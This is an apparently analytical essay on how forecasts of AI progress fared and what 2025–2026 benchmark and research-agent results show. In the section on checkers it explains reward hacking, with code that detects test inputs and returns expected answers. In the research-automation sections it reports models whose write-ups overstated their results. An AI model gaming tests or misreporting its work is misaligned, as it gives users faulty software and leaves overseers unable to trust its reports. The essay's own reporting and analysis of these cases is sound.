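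Underestimates became common again the following year. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a clear example from late 2025. The panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The section had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, but a few lucky answers cannot explain an error of five years.

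In October 2026 Todd went through the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. The panel's members had been asked about several of these measures:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
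| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too slow. In mathematics, he had given a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The panel's experts did somewhat better than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040.

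Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low scores to rise by the same number of points each time, when steady progress tends to multiply them. If the best result on a test has gone from 2% to 4%, it may next reach 8% and then 16%, but someone who expects another two points each time will predict 6% and 8%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

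Todd's review may favour early dates, because he has long argued that AGI could arrive by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to include. But the panel's own figures show the same pattern. In spring 2026, its experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey had closed. Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

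### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions about AI and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such people are right.

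Some of these predictions now look more late than wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. Both companies are among the most eager to use AI, so the figures don't show that Amodei and Altman have been right about the whole economy, even a year late.

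Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb for the past 18 months, that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the results in mathematics, and Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". But Todd's rule comes from predictions a few months ahead, and it would be a mistake to apply the same multiple to a forecast of general AI. For example, Musk's prediction, the closest of the four to a forecast of general AI, has not clearly come true at any company, unlike the prediction about code.

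### What a record on benchmarks is worth

To forecast when general AI will arrive, people have to estimate how fast measurable abilities will improve and how much else is necessary. Benchmarks can test only the first estimate. For example, Lifland and Erdil could agree on every score for the next two years and still disagree about AGI by more than a decade, because Erdil thinks benchmarks capture less of what matters. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores on average than the rest, but both groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy for 2025 therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's date for HLMI.

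Results from the 2022 tournament suggest the same. Participants also estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100, and their estimates had no clear connection with their accuracy on short-term questions. These estimates concern risks rather than dates for AGI, but both require judgements about the distant future that short-term questions don't test.

Still, repeated underestimates should make people expect general AI somewhat sooner. How much sooner depends on what caused the errors. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and AGI by 2050 if it comes this century, a gap of about 20 years. Suppose AI reaches the software milestone in 2028, as the median superforecaster expects. If the experts were wrong only about software tasks, AGI would still take another 20 years and arrive in 2048. If AI is progressing twice as fast at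 everything than they expected, AGI would take another 10 years and arrive in 2038.

The surprise in mathematics is harder to interpret. Researchers who expected AI to need until the 2050s to solve a famous open problem misjudged both the speed of progress and which kinds of work would be difficult for AI. Their forecasts of decades for other work may be equally unreliable, but they could be too long or too short, since doing laundry turned out to be harder for AI than writing essays.

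Revenue may be better evidence than test scores, because it shows that customers find AI useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect general AI early had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late had predicted. Revenue grew faster in 2025 than even most people in the first group had expected, which counts against the second half of his remark. This growth is a stronger reason to revise a late forecast like Erdil's, which relies on revenue growth, than one based on the view that a necessary idea is still missing.

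AI systems have recently become very good forecasters themselves. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on current events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Asking such a system for the date of general AI presents the same difficulty as asking a person, because its success has been on questions with answers a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success declines on other kinds of question. A year earlier, AI forecasters had done significantly worse on questions that began with "if".

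## Can neural networks learn what probabilistic programs build in?

Revenue and most benchmark scores are poor evidence of whether neural networks lack an essential part. Testing the abilities that critics thought were missing, one at a time, is more informative. Several of these are built into probabilistic programs, which can combine known parts freely, search for a rule that fits a few examples, simulate an environment and express uncertainty about their conclusions. With the right structure, they can also learn from very little data. By late 2026 neural networks had largely acquired the first three abilities, at least where the rules are fixed and the answers checkable. They are uneven at expressing uncertainty and still weak at lasting learning from experience.

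### Combining known parts

Anyone who hears that "dax" is a verb can use it at once in "dax twice and then dax again", as *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out, even without knowing what daxing is. A program can do this too, because its definition of "twice" works for any action:

```
twice(action) = do the action, then do it again
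```

Brenden Lake, one of the creators of the handwriting model, and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks generalise in this way in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Their data set, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 commands in simple English with the actions they describe. For example, "jump twice and walk left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK. They trained recurrent networks, the main type of language network before the transformer, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended on how they divided the data:

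| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% |
| Those that need longer action sequences than any in training | 21% |
| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", as well as "jump" by itself, but they still couldn't carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni thought this was probably one reason neural networks need very large training sets.

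Another explanation is that "jump" appeared in training only as a complete command, so a network that learned never to combine it with anything would have made no mistakes. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* attributes the failures to the networks memorising real regularities of this kind in the training data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. To avoid the problem, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combination, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably better but, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), still did not learn the underlying rules.

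Different training should solve the problem if the training data caused it, and Lake and Baroni themselves showed this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language. In one task "dax" might mean a red circle and in the next a blue one, so memorising word meanings didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then recombine them. On new tasks it gave the correct answer about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. The same kind of training reduced errors on the "jump" test to below 1%, but the network still failed completely on longer action sequences.

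Language models had already overcome that last obstacle with some help. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve these in order. The model then got 99.7% of the long commands right, compared with 16% with an ordinary chain of thought. People supplied the method of breaking up the commands, but reasoning models have since learned to divide up problems themselves, and the long proofs of 2026 would be impossible without this ability.

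So networks can learn to recombine familiar parts without having that ability built into their design. It is less clear how well they can do this with unfamiliar rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. That lower score comes from a single game, and several stronger models have come out since July.

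A better test would first teach a model new rules until it applied each one correctly 99% of the time, then give it problems that each require five of them. If the model can combine the rules, it should solve about 95% of these problems, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. If it solved only 40%, that would mean something is going wrong when it combines them.

### Finding a rule from a few examples

In François Chollet's first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and then a new grid to transform. In a typical puzzle, every "before" grid might contain several grey shapes, one of which is red in the "after" grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in the first two examples, only the third example shows which rule is correct. An answer counts only if every square is right.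 ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with games.

| Version | Earlier result | Best result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all leading models, spring 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and are for commercial models, which companies run on their own servers. The annual contest is stricter, because the puzzles are secret and entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner spent $0.20 per puzzle and that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the 2026 contest and three other teams passed 85%, scores that leaked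 answers can't easily explain because the puzzles are secret.

Chollet expected progress to come from searching over programs, and such a search has a natural connection with Bayes' rule. Case and Danger, whose solver contains no neural network, look for the program that best compresses the examples. This means minimising a total:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it still needs

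If each additional bit of program halves the prior probability, and each additional bit of corrections halves the likelihood, then the program with the shortest total length, counting its corrections, has the highest posterior probability. The solver also keeps the next-shortest programs, which gives it a rough posterior over rules such as "largest" and "leftmost". It uses about 30 seconds of CPU time on each puzzle.

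The winning systems have used program search much less than Chollet's theory would suggest. Case and Danger describe the winner of the 2025 contest as purely neural. The top paper prize that year went to work on very small networks that repeatedly refine an answer. ARC Prize lists the second prize as going to a system in which language models evolve programs. In 2026 a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, slightly more than Case and Danger's combination of program search and a neural system. Faisal attributes the year's gains to both symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle as it works.

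The large commercial models are harder to classify. A model that writes "perhaps it recolours the leftmost shape", checks this against the third example and then tries another rule is searching over rules, though it writes them in English. But it learned to search this way during training, without anyone specifying a language of possible programs.

Chollet was right that pretraining alone would not be enough, as GPT-4o's 5% shows. His idea that networks need a separate program-search component has held up less well. It is still doubtful whether models can solve new types of problem without practice. On each new version of ARC, they scored very low at first and improved only after the format was public, while people could solve it at once. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 came out, so the company could have trained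 it on similar games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If models that finished training before the release do well on the first day, the doubt will largely disappear. If they start near zero again and catch up within six months, that will suggest they need practice with each type of problem, which people don't.

### Modelling an unfamiliar environment

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to gather evidence that a static puzzle would present all at once. It must decide what to try, work out what its actions do and predict what will happen next. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, tested this with 43 small grid worlds. After exploring a world freely, the player had to predict a hidden part of a scene, plan a route to a goal or notice a change in the rules. The 517 human participants outperformed three leading models, and giving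 the models more computing power helped in only some of the worlds.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, scores players on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that finishes a level but takes ten times as many actions as that player scores 1%. Models that scored below 1% in the spring were certainly doing badly, but their scores don't show that they understood nothing.

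For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a strategy for each game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The models tended to identify individual effects without connecting them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that by its sixth step in one game, Opus 4.7 had found that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, which would fit the criticism that neural networks match patterns instead of building models.

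The testing software caused part of the problem. It discarded a model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and recent moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of the paint game, while no leading model had got past the first in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its overall score was 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

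ARC Prize tested the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, at six reasoning-effort settings. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software and from 96.7% to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. Preserving its reasoning improved Astra's scores more than increasing its reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median successful person.

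Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers have no access to the software behind the 99.9% score. Chollet accepts general settings if any customer can use them, they aren't designed for the test, and the developer reports them clearly. Other companies' models have also come close to 100% with their own settings. Scores are still lower with the standard software, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, but the gap is narrowing.

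The cost is still high. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. If half of the 110 non-public games were in the test set, that is about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Another approach represents the environment as a program from the start. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model watch a short period of play and write many small programs, each predicting one aspect of what happens next. In Pong, one program might predict that the ball keeps moving and another that it bounces off a paddle. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

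probability of next state ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Each p is the probability that one small program gives to the next state, and each w is a weight that gradient descent adjusts. Programs that predict badly end up with low weights. A planner could use the combined model to play Pong and the much harder Montezuma's Revenge, including levels it had not seen. The combined model is a probabilistic model of an environment, learned from a few observations, but a neural network wrote the programs in it.

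For games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the limit that Lake and colleagues described in 2016 no longer applies. But these games contain no chance events, and a player can win without being able to answer other questions about the game. The tests from 2025 are better in that respect. If today's models could explore a world with random events and other agents, and then answer questions about goals they had never pursued, there would be little reason to deny that they build models of the world. If they won the games but failed the questions, that would suggest they learn something narrower.

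### Knowing what one does not know

A probabilistic program includes uncertainty in its answer, whereas language models often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), developed for the firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model can't look anything up, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than a wrong one. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying that it isn't certain counts as abstaining.

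The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)

When the most accurate models of 2025 didn't get a question right, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 got 39% of the benchmark's questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53% right, with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

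By fall 2026 the leading models' hallucination rates had diverged. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. But the spread shows that large neural networks don't have to guess frequently. How often they guess depends on what companies train them to do. Jackson and colleagues note that most benchmarks reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

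A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Argon must have got fewer than half right, or its net score would have put it among the top three.

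The hallucination rate is also quite different from calibration. A calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 60% sure of its best answer to each. A correct answer adds a point to the net score and an incorrect one subtracts a point, so the model should answer every question. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on every question it didn't get right. If it were 40% sure of each answer, it should abstain every time, and its hallucination rate would be zero, even though it would be just as well calibrated.

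The test records only whether a model answers, but a posterior assigns a probability to each possible answer. Some evidence suggests that networks can produce such probabilities. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that after pretraining, the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that later training made the match much worse. Zhang and colleagues improved the match in two small models by training them on posteriors. An AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup is stronger evidence, because such contests reward accurate probabilities.

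A probabilistic program's posterior is wrong if the program is wrong, but its probabilities are at least consistent with one another. One could test whether neural networks have matched this by asking a network for probabilities on thousands of new questions in many fields, then checking whether the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time and whether its probabilities for related questions obey the laws of probability. Until a network passes both checks, this limit remains, though it has weakened.

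### Learning efficiently, and keeping what one learns

Neural networks still need far more text than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Some of this difference is due to how companies train their models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that limited the training text to 100 million words, in which the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions. But the contest mostly tested grammar and basic understanding of language, and nobody has trained a network on that little text and obtained a model that can write software or prove theorems. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so the amount of text is not the only difference.

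Efficiency has improved more in games. DeepMind's network trained for 924 hours on Frostbite. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network for only two hours on each of 26 Atari games, and its median score was slightly above the human level. The network planned ahead using a model of the game that it had learned, but it remained far behind people on Frostbite.

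A system can therefore be efficient in two ways, by learning a new task from little experience or by needing little data for its initial training. Astra can learn a new game in fewer actions than a person, but only after a company has trained it on an enormous amount of data. For many purposes the second kind of efficiency matters less, because the company pays for the initial training once and can then run millions of copies. It does matter in fields where that much data doesn't exist.

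Retaining what a model learns after release is a separate problem. Companies normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it, so whatever it works out during a task is lost afterwards unless other software saves it as notes or preserved reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much such software can help within one game. It helps less with knowledge that is hard to write down, such as an employee's feel for a customer's moods after years of work. A model can also use only a limited amount of text at once, so after thousands of tasks it has to find the right note when it needs it.

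Updating the weights would avoid these difficulties, but when gradient descent adjusts weights to fit new data, it can damage older abilities that rely on the same weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a small language model rewrite each passage it read as training material and then train itself on the result. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the content without seeing the passage, up from 33%. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

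The coin program from the beginning doesn't have this problem. After five heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 0.78. If this becomes the new prior and a sixth flip also gives heads, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.88, the same result as processing all six flips together. But the program can only learn about the kinds of coin that its author listed, so it doesn't offer a ready solution for systems that have to learn new jobs.

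Of the limits critics predicted, the inability to learn continually has held up best. A convincing test would be to give an agent a real job for a year without letting its developer retrain it. If the agent improved as much as a new employee and kept its other skills, the limit would be gone, whether the agent relied on notes or on changes to its weights. If it stopped improving within days, that would support Hassabis and others who still consider continual learning unsolved.

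### Which side can claim networks that write code?

Marcus considers Astra's symbolic notes and game-specific programs a vindication, and the success of *PoE-World* also suggests that explicit models, in symbols or code, are useful. But nobody gave Astra its notation, and other results also suggest that people don't have to build such models into AI systems. Duke University researchers gave Opus 4.6 software that people had designed for one ARC-AGI-3 environment, and the model scored 97.1% there but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In the middle of the year, only one of the three winning entries in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had its agent write code, and ARC Prize reports that the team behind it found hand-made tools counterproductive. The team credited its gains to better underlying models and the ability to process images.

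Astra did not need to run code either. It scored 99.9% without a computer and had access to one only in a separate experiment. Code could still be necessary for problems that are too long to work through in text. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same unfamiliar problems three times: with no code, with a general programming language, and with reasoning tools designed by experts. A large gain from the programming language would show the value of programs. Only a further gain from the expert-designed tools would support the view that people need to supply the structure.

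Probabilistic programming deserves less credit for this success. Astra's programs, such as a maze solver, needed no random choices because the games contain no chance events. Wong and colleagues' system and *PoE-World* do use probabilities, but in both cases researchers told the language model what form its programs should take. The evidence for the probabilistic approach would be stronger if a model, given an ordinary programming language and a world with hidden causes and unreliable observations, wrote random choices and Bayesian inference into its programs without being told to.

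## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Neural networks have improved most at proofs, puzzles and games whose answers a computer can check, but much paid work has no such answers. No program can tell within seconds whether a lesson plan, a merger or a research project was a good idea, and experts may disagree about it for years. If the skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to such work, METR's trend for software is a rough guide to other jobs too, perhaps with a delay. If they don't, AI companies need another way to teach models open-ended work, and general AI could be much further away than the trend implies. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

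Most of the direct evidence comes from AI research, a convenient case because some parts have a clear score and others, such as choosing a research question, have none.

### What a checker provides

Suppose a company is training a model to write proofs in Lean. The model makes 16 attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts four. Those four get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. A common training method compares each reward with the average for the group:

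signal = reward − average reward

The average is 0.25, so each accepted proof gets a signal of +0.75, which makes its text more probable, and each rejected proof gets −0.25, which makes its text less probable. If Lean rejects all 16, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method needs problems the model can already solve occasionally.

A round of training on a thousand theorems requires 16,000 verdicts, which computers can produce unattended. If the model were writing research proposals instead, and an expert paid $100 an hour needed an hour to judge each one, the same number of verdicts would cost $1.6 million and take eight working years of expert time. The verdict on a business decision might not be available until years later.

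Software tests are a less reliable checker than Lean. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, but every test uses a list with an odd number of entries. Code that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will pass, although it is wrong for lists of even length. The model could also write code that recognises the test lists and returns the expected answers. If genuine attempts pass 20% of the time and this trick always passes, the trick is five times as likely to earn a reward. Training will then favour the trick, a problem known as reward hacking.

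Even code that passes the tests without cheating may not be good enough. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data reaching a certain type of model. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, GPUs for experiments and internet access. It couldn't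 look up the findings because they weren't public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

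But the papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap". The agents kept revising their papers in response to criticism, but usually by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, and each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

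Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and saw most of the same failures, so faulty software is an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge other weaknesses, including the tiny sample and the fact that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Some members of the team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study also didn't test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and good researchers might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days.

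### Inventing a method when there is a score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested models on a task between checkable and open-ended work. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, so progress was measurable, but they had to find the idea themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

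Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic could achieve because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is harder to discount, and it suggests that even a reliable score doesn't help much if none of the model's ideas is good enough.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence for transfer. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments. A separate agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU and reported a score. The 24 human experts used the same agent, had the same budget of 40 GPU-hours and designed their experiments without AI help.

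Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing power that the model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

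The models' final scores improved far more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because late gains are usually the hardest. An expert may spend half the budget on a small final improvement, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's score in far less time. A company short of computing power would care about the faster trend, but the slower one is more relevant to whether AI can find things that people can't.

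The models also showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5 to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. But the experts' submissions had no such components either. Most of them combined known methods, so the tasks may not have required more than that.

In one side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and all intermediate scores for four tasks, so the models had to guess what mattered and build their own tests.

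| Compute multiplier on the four tasks | With scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Removing the scores roughly halved the multiplier, but the newer model's lead over the older one was at least as large without them. If this holds generally, lacking a score sets models back by about one doubling, or three months at the recent pace. That would be excellent evidence for transfer, but four tasks are too few to be sure even that the multiplier dropped. People had also chosen a hidden numerical goal for each task, so the models were still far from having to decide what to investigate.

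### Choosing what to investigate

AI researchers consider choosing worthwhile problems and methods part of "research taste". *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. They were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued. However, the comparison would count a brilliant proposal as a mismatch if nobody else had thought of it.

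*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* seems to show the opposite weakness, but it uses a very different standard. It measures how well models match what a whole field does next, which is easier for broad topics than for exact methods. Improving on one distinguished scholar's choice of questions is hard for anyone.

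METR included open-ended tasks in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The number of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve, so it is a poor measure of progress until a model produces a useful one.

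### Could AI judges provide the missing score?

If models could judge open-ended work reliably, companies could use their verdicts as rewards. This might work even if the models couldn't yet do the work well, because recognising a good paper may be easier than writing one. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer never accepted the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later criticised. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

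More direct tests show that AI judges are still worse than people. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which of each pair was better. It estimates that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of METR's tasks, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

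A judge that is right 60% of the time still provides some information, and averaging many verdicts would remove most of its mistakes if they were random. But a model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, such as favoring confident prose. Training would then reward confident prose, just as incomplete software tests reward code that works only on the test lists. Human judges are also biased, and there are too few of them. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), validating AI-generated ideas is becoming a bottleneck in science.

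### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come from real work rather than artificial tests. OpenAI estimates that, without help, its agents complete 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

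These rates don't divide neatly between checkable and open-ended work. The agents do worst on code for running models, even though engineers can test it and measure its speed. They do fairly well at communication, which has no comparable test. The tasks probably differ in length and difficulty, which could hide an effect of checkability, but tasks with good checkers are clearly not always easy.

The 29% also matters because building a training environment often means turning vaguely defined work into scored tasks. If agents become good at this, companies could make much more work checkable, and it would matter less whether skills carry over to open-ended work by themselves.

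Success rates have risen since March, but OpenAI warned that part of the increase may be due to changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). People may also avoid giving agents their most open-ended work, and if so, the success rates are weak evidence of how well agents would do it.

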